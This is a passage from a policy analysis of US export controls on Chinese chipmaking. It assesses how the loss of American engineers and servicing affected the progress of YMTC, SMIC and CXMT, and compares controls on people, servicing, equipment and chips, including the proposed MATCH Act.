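A Chinese fab's sources of know-how therefore include toolmakers, customers, former employees of foreign chipmakers, and the equipment itself, as well as its American staff. The equipment contains some of its designers' knowledge, which is why the steel plants that received no training gained anything at all.

Knowledge can also travel without anyone changing jobs. In a thesis chapter written with Gaia Dossi, Coluccia studied the nearly four million English people who settled in the United States during the age of mass migration. British patents between 1870 and 1940 shifted towards the technologies these emigrants had encountered in America. People who moved back were not the main reason, and contact with those who stayed in America seems to have been enough. Similarly, an engineer who leaves Shanghai for California can still answer a former colleague's question,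 though the rule may make that answer illegal if it helps to service a tool.

The US-person rule by itself closes one of these channels, and only for one nationality. It was introduced in October 2022 alongside controls that closed much of the toolmakers' channel as well. The steel plants give reason to expect the two measures together to do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, since training was worth most where there were modern machines to use it on. But Giorcelli and Li had no plants with the training and old machines, so they could not test this directly. A study of Chinese fabs would need to do so.

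Such a study would need records of individual engineers. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* is a useful model. It combines data on more than 5,000 North American specialists who went to work in Soviet Karelia with the accounts of every enterprise in the region, so as to measure what they added to labour productivity. For a fab, the equivalent would be:

- which engineers worked on which process steps, with their dates, nationalities and previous employers;
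- the defect density or failure rate of each step, week by week;
- the make of each tool, and the dates on which its maker stopped servicing it;
- the arrival of replacements, new tools and new customers.

A researcher could then compare steps within the same fab, some of which lost an American engineer in October 2022 while others did not:

defects = step effect + week effect + δ × American left + σ × servicing withdrawn + error

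Here δ is the damage from losing the person and σ the damage from losing the toolmaker. Summing δ over all the affected steps and dividing by the fab's total yield loss would give the share due to losing people. But American engineers may have worked mostly on American tools, in which case a step lost both at once and the two effects can't be separated. The most informative steps would be those where an American worked on a Japanese or Dutch machine that its maker continued to service, and those where a Chinese engineer worked on an American machine.

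Chinese fabs hold most of these records and have no reason to release them. Toolmakers have service logs, and BIS has the licence applications that American engineers and their employers filed. Patents and online professional profiles would show where some of the engineers went, but measuring what the fabs lost would require yields by process step.

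## Chinese yields and process nodes after October 2022

Outsiders don't have yields by process step, so they have to judge the US-person rule from weaker evidence: news reports of who left, chips that laboratories buy and take apart, and what the companies tell investors. Most of this evidence concerns the chipmakers SMIC (logic), YMTC (NAND flash memory) and CXMT (DRAM). BIS appears to have set its three thresholds with these companies in mind, according to The China Project's October 2022 analysis, *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same*.

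### Who left, and how fast

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA began pulling their engineers out of Chinese fabs on 12 October 2022, the day the rule took effect, according to Han and Ke's *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants*. KLA and Lam took dozens of support staff out of YMTC and paused upgrades to its tools, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*. The China Project wrote that American toolmakers had left virtually all the Chinese fabs they supported, including those of SMIC and CXMT. Leaving every fab was the cautious choice, because BIS had published no list of advanced fabs and a single advanced line could bring a whole site under the rule. The credit rating agency S&P Global described a narrower step by KLA, which stopped servicing the lines that made advanced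 chips.

The US-person rule may not have been the main reason for these withdrawals. BIS had also just put YMTC on its unverified list, which restricts a company's access to American technology. Bloomberg's reporters could not tell whether the toolmakers were responding to that or to the other new restrictions, according to TTNews' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*. ASML did less, standing down only its American employees, and The China Project thought there were few of them. Its other engineers could keep working.

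*China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (Reuters, 24 October 2022) relayed a *Financial Times* report that YMTC had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave. Several had already gone, but the newspaper could not establish how many more would have to. According to the technology news site Fudzilla, which retold the report, a senior YMTC engineer said some of the Americans had been key to the company's advances in NAND. An executive at a state-backed chipmaker in Shanghai said the company had sent its American staff to work from home and withdrawn a job offer to another American. It was also negotiating the exit of several who would not give up their passports.

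YMTC's most senior US passport holder, Simon Yang, stepped aside before the rule came out. He had run the company since its founding in 2016. He had earlier managed research and manufacturing at Intel and served as SMIC's chief operating officer, according to SEMI's conference biography *Simon Yang*. SCMP's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC replaces CEO* attributed his departure to personal reasons, while two of the *Financial Times*' sources blamed pressure from Washington. If those two were right, YMTC was already adjusting before October 2022, and a comparison that starts then would miss part of the effect. But Yang became deputy chair, according to Asia Financial, so YMTC may have continued to benefit from his experience.

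One industry executive told The China Project, wrongly, that a company like YMTC could keep going for three months at most without software and other updates from its toolmakers.

### YMTC

Four years later, YMTC was making more wafers and more advanced NAND flash chips. NAND flash stores data in cells stacked on top of one another. To make it, a fab lays down hundreds of films and etches narrow holes down through all of them. The holes are 7 to 10 micrometres deep, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*. Each new generation mostly adds layers instead of shrinking the pattern, so the hardest steps are deposition and etching. YMTC therefore depended less on lithography than SMIC or CXMT did, and more on the kinds of machines that Applied and Lam make.

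YMTC began mass-producing 128-layer chips in 2021 and had announced 232-layer ones by late 2022, according to the IDTechEx assessment in Evertiq's *The impact of US sanctions on the Chinese semiconductor landscape*. By April 2026 it had reached about 270 layers, unveiled a drive with 294-layer chips and planned to make chips with more than 300 layers later that year, according to The Korea Herald's *China's YMTC closes in on NAND leaders as Korea moves upmarket*. The 270-layer and 294-layer chips may be the same generation, since companies sometimes count layers that store no data. Samsung was then at 286 layers and SK Hynix at 321.

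YMTC looks less impressive when its layer counts are compared with its competitors' by date. In 2022 its 232-layer chips put it roughly level with the leaders, since Micron had started making chips with that many layers only that summer. Samsung and SK Hynix reached 286 and 321 layers respectively in 2024. By this measure YMTC fell a year or two behind, a lag that reflects all causes combined.

YMTC also expanded, processing 1.77 million wafers in 2025, up from 1.29 million in 2024, The Korea Herald reports. Its two fabs can handle about 200,000 wafers a month, and it plans three more of up to 100,000 each, according to Evertiq's *YMTC plans new fabs to boost capacity amid rising US-China tensions* (2026).

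Market share per wafer gives a rough check on yields, because a fab with poor yields has less to sell from each wafer. UBS put YMTC's share of the NAND market in 2025 at 11.8% and Samsung's at 30.4%, Evertiq reports. That gives YMTC 6.7 points of market share for every million wafers it processed. Samsung won about 6.5 if it processed 4.7 million wafers, the number the research firm Omdia expects for 2026. YMTC would have trouble matching Samsung on this measure if its yields were far lower. But the two companies sell different mixes of products, so the comparison could easily miss a yield gap of 10 points.

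### SMIC

Accounts of SMIC's position in 2022 differ. IDTechEx thought it was mass-producing at 14 nm and still researching 7 nm, but STEEL Team and colleagues count N+1, which SMIC was already shipping, as its first 7 nm process. Huawei's Kirin 9000s, the phone processor that made SMIC's 7 nm work famous in late 2023, used the second version, N+2. SMIC had probably done much of the development before the American engineers left, so the chip is weak evidence that the rule failed.

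The third version, N+3, is a better test. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart for paying clients, identified it in Huawei's Kirin 9030 in December 2025, more than three years after the rule (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). It found N+3 significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. In June 2026 STEEL Team and colleagues published detailed measurements of N+3 and compared them with those of a phone chip made on TSMC's 6 nm process, N6. They give some dimensions of N+2 only as percentage changes, and the N+2 column below is calculated from those.

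| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between transistor gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell, the basic block of a circuit | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Distance between the tightest wires | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | about 93 million | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

A transistor's area depends mainly on the distance between gates multiplied by the height of the cell. That product is 15,876 nm² for SMIC's N+2 process and 12,996 nm² for its N+3, so N+3 fits about 22% more transistors into the same area. N+3 and N6 have the same distance between gates, so N+3's 5% density advantage comes entirely from its 5% shorter cells.

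SMIC saved some cell height by placing the electrical contact directly on top of the gate, whereas TSMC puts it to one side in N6. SMIC also etched thinner, taller fins, about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times at TSMC. Such fins are fragile and hard to make uniform. STEEL Team and colleagues warn that the measurements come from a handful of cuts, but SMIC evidently solved some hard etching problems after October 2022. Matching N6 also took more work because SMIC had to use fourfold patterning for its tightest wires, while TSMC's are far enough apart for double patterning.

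A teardown can't reveal yield, because faulty chips never get into phones. SMIC's record sales can't reveal it either. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that SMIC's revenue reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but most of the wafers it sells are for older processes, where its costs are competitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the previous quarter's growth mostly to chips other than processors, such as power-management parts.

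Analysts disagree about how much further SMIC can shrink its transistors. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told The Economist that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. STEEL Team and colleagues outline a possible fourth version of SMIC's process with 137.8 million transistors per mm², about as dense as TSMC's 5 nm process. They expect it to take longer and cost more than N+3 did.

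SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese contract chipmaker, at the government's direction, according to the same teardown. If Hua Hong reaches SMIC's yields quickly, Chinese engineers can pass on this know-how without foreign help. A long delay would suggest that much of it is still in the heads of SMIC's staff.

### CXMT

CXMT is a weaker test because the controls probably affected it less at first. IDTechEx reports that in late 2022 CXMT made its main products on a 19 nm process and was moving towards 17 nm. The original rule covered DRAM at 18 nm or less, so it applied to the 17 nm process but probably not to the 19 nm one. Applied and Lam also had export licences to supply CXMT with tools in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*.

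CXMT's best-documented advance is its fourth-generation process, G4. STEEL Team and colleagues found CXMT memory, packaged in late 2025, in one version of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone. They estimate it stores about 0.3 gigabits per mm², roughly the density of its rivals' 1z generation. Other versions of the phone used Samsung memory from the next generation, 1a, which Samsung has made in volume since 2022. Jeongdong Choe of TechInsights told Tom's Hardware, for *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, that his firm had measured G4's half-pitch at 14.8 nm.

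The only information so far on the fifth generation, G5, comes from CXMT, which says that it has a half-pitch of 11.95 nm and gives at least 50% more chips per wafer than G4. In October 2026 the company said that mass production had begun, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). TechInsights had not analysed the process.

If CXMT's description of its G5 process is accurate, the company has advanced quickly, though perhaps with help from Samsung know-how that prosecutors in Seoul say it obtained.

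CXMT has had much more trouble with stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). DigiTimes reported in 2024 that CXMT had begun mass-producing HBM2, an early generation. CXMT had aimed to mass-produce the later HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but in April it was still ordering only enough material for samples, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*. By September it had started trial production of HBM3E, an improved version of HBM3, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

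Only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips meet specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to two unnamed people cited in *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Each HBM3E chip is a stack of memory chips, and stacking turns small differences in skill into large differences in yield. Suppose a stack has eight memory chips, one bad chip ruins it, and there are no other losses. SK Hynix then gets each memory chip right about 96% of the time, since 0.96 to the eighth power is about 0.7. CXMT gets each one right 82–86% of the time. Its failure rate per memory chip is three or four times as high, and it gets less than half as many working stacks.

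Independent laboratories have confirmed some of the three companies' milestones, while others rest on company statements or unnamed sources:

| Company | Date | Milestone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC | Late 2022 | 128 layers in mass production, 232 announced | IDTechEx, in Evertiq |
| YMTC | April 2026 | About 270 layers; 294 in a new drive | Industry sources, in The Korea Herald |
| SMIC | 2022 | First 7 nm chips (N+1) | STEEL Team and colleagues |
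| SMIC | Late 2023 | N+2, in the Kirin 9000s | STEEL Team and colleagues |
| SMIC | Late 2025 | N+3, in the Kirin 9030 | Teardowns by TechInsights and STEEL Team and colleagues |
| CXMT | Late 2022 | 19 nm DRAM, moving towards 17 nm | IDTechEx, in Evertiq |
| CXMT | Late 2025 | G4 memory in a Huawei phone | Teardown by STEEL Team and colleagues |
| CXMT | October 2026 | G5 in mass production | Company statement, in The Korea Times |
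| CXMT | Autumn 2026 | HBM3E samples with customers, limited production planned | Unnamed sources, in The Standard |

### The reported yields

Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made with DUV machines in China at about 40%, compared with a usual 80%, according to an Economist article that the Hindustan Times carried in December 2026. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that SMIC's 5 nm and 7 nm processes yield less than a third of TSMC's and that SMIC's prices are 40–50% higher. If those are prices per wafer, and TSMC's yield is 80%, a working chip from SMIC costs about three and a half times as much. SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's defect density is also consistent with a low yield.

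All of these figures suggest that SMIC is well behind, but the two yields come without a chip size. If 40% refers to a 6 cm² AI processor, the simple Poisson formula implies a yield of about 81% on the 1.4 cm² Kirin 9030 made with the same process. If 40% refers to the phone chip instead, the yield on the AI processor would be about 2%, leaving SMIC almost none to sell. The benchmark is also hard to interpret without a chip size. An 80% yield on a 6 cm² chip would probably require a process with fewer defects than TSMC's, so the insiders may have had smaller chips in mind.

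Yield also depends on what counts as a working chip. AI processors contain many identical cores, and companies often sell chips with a few of them switched off. Suppose half of the 0.92 fatal defects that an average chip has at a 40% yield fall in cores, and the chip can still go on sale with one faulty core. Its yield is then

exp(−0.46) × exp(−0.46) × (1 + 0.46) = 58%

The first factor is the chance of no defect outside the cores, and the product of the other two is the chance of at most one defect inside them. The wafer is the same in both cases.

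Low yields on large chips are plausible in any case. TechInsights expected N+3 to perform poorly on large chips because the process is new and relies on DUV (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, 2026). But the insiders are anonymous, and some may work for companies that gain or lose from export controls. SMIC doesn't publish yields that would settle the matter.

Even an accurate yield figure would not show the effect of the US-person rule, because SMIC introduced N+2 and N+3 after October 2022 and there are no earlier yields to compare with.

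### Other causes

The equipment controls began in the same week as the US-person rule. Two months later BIS moved YMTC to the Entity List, barring American companies from supplying it without a licence. YMTC then reportedly cut up to 10% of its staff (Silicon UK, *Blacklisted China Chip Giant YMTC Cuts 'Hundreds' Of Staff*). Apple had also dropped plans to buy its memory. An engineer who left YMTC that winter might have done so because of the US-person rule or because the company was shrinking.

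The chip market was falling too. S&P Global described Micron cutting production and investment that autumn, and SMIC used only 68.1% of its capacity in the first quarter of 2023. A slump can slow learning even if no engineer leaves. Suppose a fab has made 100,000 wafers and plans to make another 100,000 next year. At a learning rate of 20%, cost per wafer falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles, so the fab's cost should fall by 20% over the year. If weak demand lets it make only 70,000 wafers, its cost should fall by about 16%.

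Stockpiles and later purchases can hide damage. One of Bloomberg's sources expected YMTC to keep some lines running on stored components. If the parts lasted a year, the loss of servicing would hurt the fab a year late, and outsiders might blame something else. Chinese companies also bought most of their immersion scanners after 2022, and in 2026 the memory boom brought YMTC and CXMT enormous profits to spend on engineers and equipment.

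Economists do not seem to have published a study that separates the effect of losing people from the effect of losing goods. The two would be hard to separate by comparing companies before and after October 2022, because all the measures began at nearly the same time and only three companies ran the most advanced Chinese-owned fabs. Share prices have the same limitation. SMIC's shares fell 9.3% over three days, according to TTNews, but this at best reflects what investors thought of all the measures together. The fall in Naura's shares is more informative. A Chinese toolmaker should gain customers when foreign tools become unavailable, yet Naura's shares fell by the daily limit two days running. Investors may have been worried about its American employees, whom it had told to stop research work, or about its customers' ability to expand.

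### Comparing steps within a fab

The cleanest comparison available is probably a simpler version of the step-by-step one, which groups a fab's steps by the toolmaker's country. Before October 2022, an advanced Chinese fab might have used ASML scanners, Tokyo Electron machines to apply the photoresist, Lam etchers and KLA inspection tools. The American toolmakers' engineers then left, while most of the Dutch and Japanese toolmakers' engineers could stay. The slump, the layoffs and the state's money affected every step, so they are less likely to explain a difference that opened between the two groups.

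Suppose steps on American machines had four faults per thousand wafers before the rule and seven a year later, while steps on Dutch and Japanese machines went from four to five. Both groups got worse by at least one fault, perhaps because of layoffs, so the other two faults on American machines would be the effect of losing American servicing. That effect includes the loss of parts and software as well as people. To isolate the effect of losing people, a researcher would need Dutch or Japanese machines whose service teams had lost an American. ASML's decision to stand down only its American employees created only a few such cases, and some of those Americans may have returned once BIS exempted staff of foreign toolmakers.

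The comparison has other weaknesses. Bad etching can show up as a fault several steps later, perhaps on a Japanese machine. KLA's tools also find many of the faults, so if they drift after KLA's engineers leave, the fault counts become unreliable at every step. Electrical tests of finished wafers would be more reliable, but they don't identify the faulty step as easily. Japan and the Netherlands also tightened their controls during 2023, which leaves a clean period of less than a year, enough for about three trips through an advanced line.

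Nobody has published fault rates by step, so the evidence is indirect. Chinese fabs have replaced foreign machines mostly at the steps where American toolmakers were strong. YMTC's third fab gets more than half of its tools from Chinese suppliers, including many of its etching and deposition machines, but still imports its scanners, according to Tom's Hardware. Naura supplies etchers for chips with more than 300 layers. YMTC wants Chinese suppliers to provide as much as 70% of the tools in its fourth fab (Wang 2026, *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*).

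This could mean that losing American servicing pushed YMTC to switch. But Chinese toolmakers were already better at etching than at lithography, and Beijing now rejects most new fabs that buy less than half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. In inspection, however, China had no domestic alternative to KLA's measuring tools in early 2025, an analyst told Fortune (2025), and Chinese fabs "will do anything" to get them. A lasting effect of lost servicing would therefore be easiest to find in the steps that depend on KLA, though a researcher would have to separate it from the effect of the tool shortage.

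Comparing the companies gives crude evidence that access to machines mattered more than servicing. YMTC's hardest steps were those that Applied and Lam specialised in, so it should have suffered most if losing American service engineers had been decisive. But it has stayed closer to the world's leaders than SMIC or CXMT, whose progress depends more on lithography, where ASML's engineers kept working. This doesn't show that servicing was unimportant, because YMTC also had Chinese suppliers to turn to and might have overtaken Samsung without the rule.

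### How much the rule could have cost

The strongest forecasts of 2022, that advanced Chinese fabs would shut down within three months, were wrong. By late 2026, YMTC, SMIC and CXMT had each advanced by at least one generation. The October 2022 controls may still have caused a smaller delay. YMTC fell a year or two behind Samsung and SK Hynix in layer count. SMIC took a little over three years to go from its first 7 nm chips to N+3, while TSMC took about two and a half years to go from 7 nm to N6, using EUV scanners at the end.

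If these gaps measure the delay from everything that happened after October 2022, the loss of American staff probably accounts for months of it, and possibly none. The effect could be larger if new scanners and state money offset a larger loss, or if the Chinese companies would otherwise have been catching up with their rivals. The damage was probably smallest in existing processes, which Chinese fabs had practiced for years. A few experienced engineers might have made much more difference to CXMT's work on HBM3E, which was new to the company, but CXMT would also have struggled because it lacked restricted tools.

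## Controls on people, servicing, equipment and chips compared

If losing American staff delayed Chinese fabs by months at most, the control on people looks weak. The United States also restricts chipmaking machines, their maintenance and finished chips. Each control affects a different part of a fab's output, so each is hard to judge alone.

### Effects on output

A fab's output of good chips is the product of three numbers:

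good chips = wafer starts × candidate chips per wafer × yield

Wafer starts are the wafers a fab begins processing each month, and candidates are the chips that fit on a wafer, whether or not they work. The figures below are invented, for a fab that fits 60 large chips on each wafer.

| Invented case | Wafer starts a month | Yield | Good chips a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 40% | 240,000 |
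| Same machines, doubled yield | 10,000 | 80% | 480,000 |
| Half the machines | 5,000 | 40% | 120,000 |
| Machines that break down more often, and lower yield | 6,667 | 30% | 120,000 |

Doubling a fab's yield adds as many good chips as building a second identical fab, which is why experienced engineers could be so valuable. Controls on people mainly affect yield, usually by delaying improvements. Suppose the fab's yield would have risen steadily from 40% to 80% over two years, and losing engineers stretches this to three. Over the three years, the fab would make about 13 million good chips instead of 14.4 million, or 10% fewer. Each month of delay reduces output by 120,000 chips, so a delay of three to six months would reduce three years' output by 2.5–5%. The damage would be much larger if the fab got stuck at 60%, because it would lose a quarter of its output for as long as the problem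 lasted.

Equipment controls limit wafer starts. They seldom remove machines a fab already has, so the hypothetical fab can keep starting 10,000 wafers a month but can't expand to 20,000. They also lower yield when they force a fab to print fine layers in several passes.

A control on chips limits how much computing power a country can get now but doesn't restrict its fabs. Suppose the country also imports 100,000 foreign chips a month, each twice as fast as the 240,000 it makes. An airtight ban would immediately cut its monthly supply from the equivalent of 440,000 domestic chips to 240,000. If the fab later doubled its yield, supply would rise to 480,000, more than before the ban. The ban may even help the fab, since customers who can't buy abroad turn to it, as Huawei turned to SMIC, and their orders give its engineers more wafers to learn from.

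The last row of the table shows roughly what a fab might face if toolmakers stopped servicing its machines. The machines would be out of action for longer, and those still running would drift out of adjustment. Together these losses do as much harm as removing half the machines, though neither looks large alone.

### What field service engineers do

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* These engineers do preventive maintenance, calibrate the machines and replace worn parts. To calibrate a scanner, for instance, an engineer prints test patterns, measures how far each layer is offset from the one below, and adjusts the machine until the error is within its limit.

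A DUV scanner needs regular servicing, partly because its light source wears out. The light comes from an excimer laser, which fires electric pulses through a mixture of gases. The pulses use up the gas and wear away the electrodes. A laser running half the time at 6,000 pulses a second fires about 95 billion a year, and the chamber that holds the gas typically lasts for tens of billions. The chamber therefore needs replacing roughly once a year, which takes both a new chamber and someone to install it. ChinaTalk notes that ASML's own engineers replace the chambers, but the lasers come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan.

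How much of this depends on people and how much on parts? A standard formula for the share of time a machine is working helps to separate them:

uptime = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

Suppose a scanner runs for 200 hours between failures and a practised engineer fixes it in 10. Its uptime is 95%. If a less experienced engineer takes 50 hours to find the fault, uptime falls to 80%. If the practised engineer finds the fault but has to wait 190 hours for a part, it falls to 50%. When scanners limit the fab's output, the invented fab's 240,000 chips a month fall to about 200,000 with the less experienced engineer and 126,000 with the wait for a part. The missing part does more damage here because of the assumed delays, but in general engineers get quicker with practice, whereas a missing part keeps the machine idle however skilled they are.

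American toolmakers can't service equipment at advanced Chinese fabs. ASML and Tokyo Electron can, even on machines that their governments would no longer let them sell, as ChinaTalk explains. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the Dutch and Japanese governments have taken "often discreet steps" to restrict servicing at these fabs, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. American toolmakers and their allies in Congress still resent it. Senator Pete Ricketts' office complains in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) that allied companies sell the tools and servicing that American firms may not.

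### Whether fabs would stop without service

Some experts think that if ASML and Tokyo Electron withdrew, all their machines in China would stop working within a year. On this view, a machine that breaks down after the engineers leave never runs again, and a fab needs every type of machine to finish a wafer. The timing is plausible for a fab with no stock of spares, because laser chambers need regular replacement.

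ChinaTalk reports the claim but doubts it, mainly because the engineers wouldn't leave. Both companies hire most of their Chinese field staff locally, and Chinese subcontractors do some of the work. If the toolmakers withdrew, these people could keep fixing the same machines for a Chinese employer at a higher salary. ASML sends some specialists from abroad for particular jobs, and losing them would hurt a fab most.

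Parts would be harder to replace. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply light sources, and unauthorised sellers already copy many components from leaked designs. A fab could also strip some scanners for parts to keep others running. But no Chinese supplier is known to make an equivalent of the Zeiss lenses in ASML's scanners. ChinaTalk argues that if ASML's machines became inoperable, it might be a "death knell" for advanced Chinese chipmaking for some years.

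The American withdrawal of October 2022 is the closest thing to a test. YMTC was still advancing four years later, which is good evidence that such a withdrawal does not bring a fab to a sudden stop. The evidence is weaker for scanners, because YMTC could turn to Chinese toolmakers, while a fab that loses its ASML scanners has nothing comparable to buy.

The most likely outcome is a slow decline that starts with the finest layers. Suppose the overlay error of a poorly maintained scanner grows from 2.5 nm to 4 nm. Two passes could then be misaligned by about 5.7 nm, which would narrow a 20 nm gap between wires to 14.3 nm. A 28 nm line could probably tolerate that, but a 7 nm line would lose many more chips. The owner would have reason to move the scanner to older products, and outsiders might see fewer AI chips but no shutdown.

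Withdrawing service could also give Chinese companies knowledge. The lithography writer Lithos Graphein thinks ASML's machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to build scanners. According to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, Graphein thinks this company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and mine their data. While ASML employs those engineers, it can hold them to confidentiality agreements and keep its most sensitive diagnostic software to itself. A service ban would remove the best reason many of them have to stay at ASML.

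### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a law that would close the servicing gap. Its full name is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, and members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. The most recent public text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, put forward on 16 June. It would work as follows:

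1. Within 90 days, the Commerce and State departments list the "chokepoint" tools that China can't make in quantity to a comparable standard, and the Chinese facilities that concern them.
2. They ask allied governments to refuse exports of those tools to almost all of China, and of any controlled item to the listed facilities, and to require a licence for servicing there.
3. After 240 days, or 300 with a waiver, the Commerce Department imposes the controls itself on machines from any country that has not adopted them. It may claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine with any controlled American content, however little.
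4. The law expires after five years.

The MATCH Act defines servicing broadly. The definition covers both remote and in-person work, and includes training, troubleshooting, process adjustments and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance" as well as repairs and software updates. The Act would therefore cover more tacit knowledge than the US-person rule, which does not explicitly mention tuning a recipe.

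The restriction applies to servicing the machine, whoever does the work, and no clause mentions US persons. A Chinese engineer employed by ASML in Shanghai would therefore need a licence to calibrate a scanner at SMIC, just as an American would. Read literally, "all servicing" also includes work by a fab's staff on its own machines, though American officials could do little about that.

The listed facilities would include any advanced fab in China, except existing foreign-owned plants such as Samsung's. They would also include all SMIC, YMTC and CXMT plants, including their older lines, and all Chinese toolmakers. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) also names Huawei and Hua Hong.

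The two chambers' texts differ most on whether officials should approve servicing licences. The Senate's version directs officials to deny them. The U.S. House of Representatives dropped that instruction in April in its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), and the June text keeps the change. But the June text requires officials to certify every year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", directly after a clause about presuming denial for exports. A strict administration could read this as an instruction to refuse, while a lenient one could read it as requiring only that Americans and allies get equal treatment.

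The House's softer wording seems to have prevailed. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would face no outright ban. She also reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, along with two bills on chips. The final text was not yet public, and Congress had not yet voted. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but lobbyists can get additions removed late in the process. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got Congress to drop a measure on chip exports.

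Even if the bill becomes law, the allies' deadline would give China time to buy more immersion scanners. At the 2025 rate of 89 a year, it could import about 59 in 240 days, or 73 in 300. The House text mentions the risk of stockpiling and calls for officials, before extending the deadline, to describe what they have done to prevent it.

### The Dutch objections

Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing in November that his government wants the bill stopped, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma confirmed that the softer servicing terms had not changed this position and said the government would look at ways to counter the law if Congress passed it, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, an Italian summary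 of a Bloomberg report.

The main objection concerns who decides. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Dutch officials told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese business is unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it very careless and unnecessary, since rules and agreements already exist, according to a UA.News summary of another Politico article. The European Commission has taken the Dutch side.

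IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has an interest in saying so, but Khan and Brown, who favour a ban, also expect China to build its own scanners eventually. They disagree with Dassen about whether the years gained are worth the cost.

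CSIS also says that the Netherlands and Japan can't legally impose controls on their own outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-country agreement on exports with military uses. That seems too strong, because both countries tightened their controls on chipmaking tools in 2023 and 2024 without waiting for the whole group. New restrictions would still need legislative work in both countries, and CSIS doubts that either public is willing to help Washington.

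In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act would go better, because the governments have been negotiating for years and chip tools matter less to Dutch security than gas supplies did to Western Europe's. The comparison also leaves out that ASML would have more trouble defying an American order than the pipeline firms did, because its machines contain American parts that it can't quickly replace.

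### Smuggling and remote access to chips

Scanners are few, enormous and installed by specialists, but an AI chip fits in a hand, and a buyer in one country can resell it in another. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, has faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. One disputed case can't show how many chips reach China this way, but it shows why exporters find diversion hard to prevent, because the first sale was to a company outside China.

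A Chinese company also does not need to import a chip if it can rent time on one in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule tries to stop such rentals above the equivalent of about 2,500 top-end chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres that already rent more than that to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau will decide applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media use. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting rules.

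Much will depend on how BIS counts rented chips. If it counts each data centre separately, a company could rent 2,400 chips from each of ten providers, 24,000 in all, without a licence. Officials must also find out who ultimately owns a customer, which is harder than checking a shipping address.

Congress is considering more direct methods. The Chip Security Act, one of the two chip bills attached to the defence package, would have the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to have a means of tracking their location or monitoring stocks. Nvidia and others in an industry group had said that tracking was untested and might be infeasible, but Nvidia has since announced that it will require cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate its processors.

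### The four controls side by side

| | People | Servicing | Equipment | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Staff leave in days; yield suffers over months or years | Weeks to years, as parts wear out | Years, since installed machines keep running | Immediate for new purchases |
| Leakage | High | Moderate | Low for scanners, higher for other tools and parts | High |
| Allied cooperation needed | None for Americans, essential for anyone else | High | High | Moderate, mainly from countries that resell chips or rent them out |
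| Cost to the controlling side | Low | Moderate | High | High, mostly to Nvidia |
| Enforceability | Good against people with ties to America | Good against toolmakers, poor against their former staff | Good for scanners | Poor without tracking |
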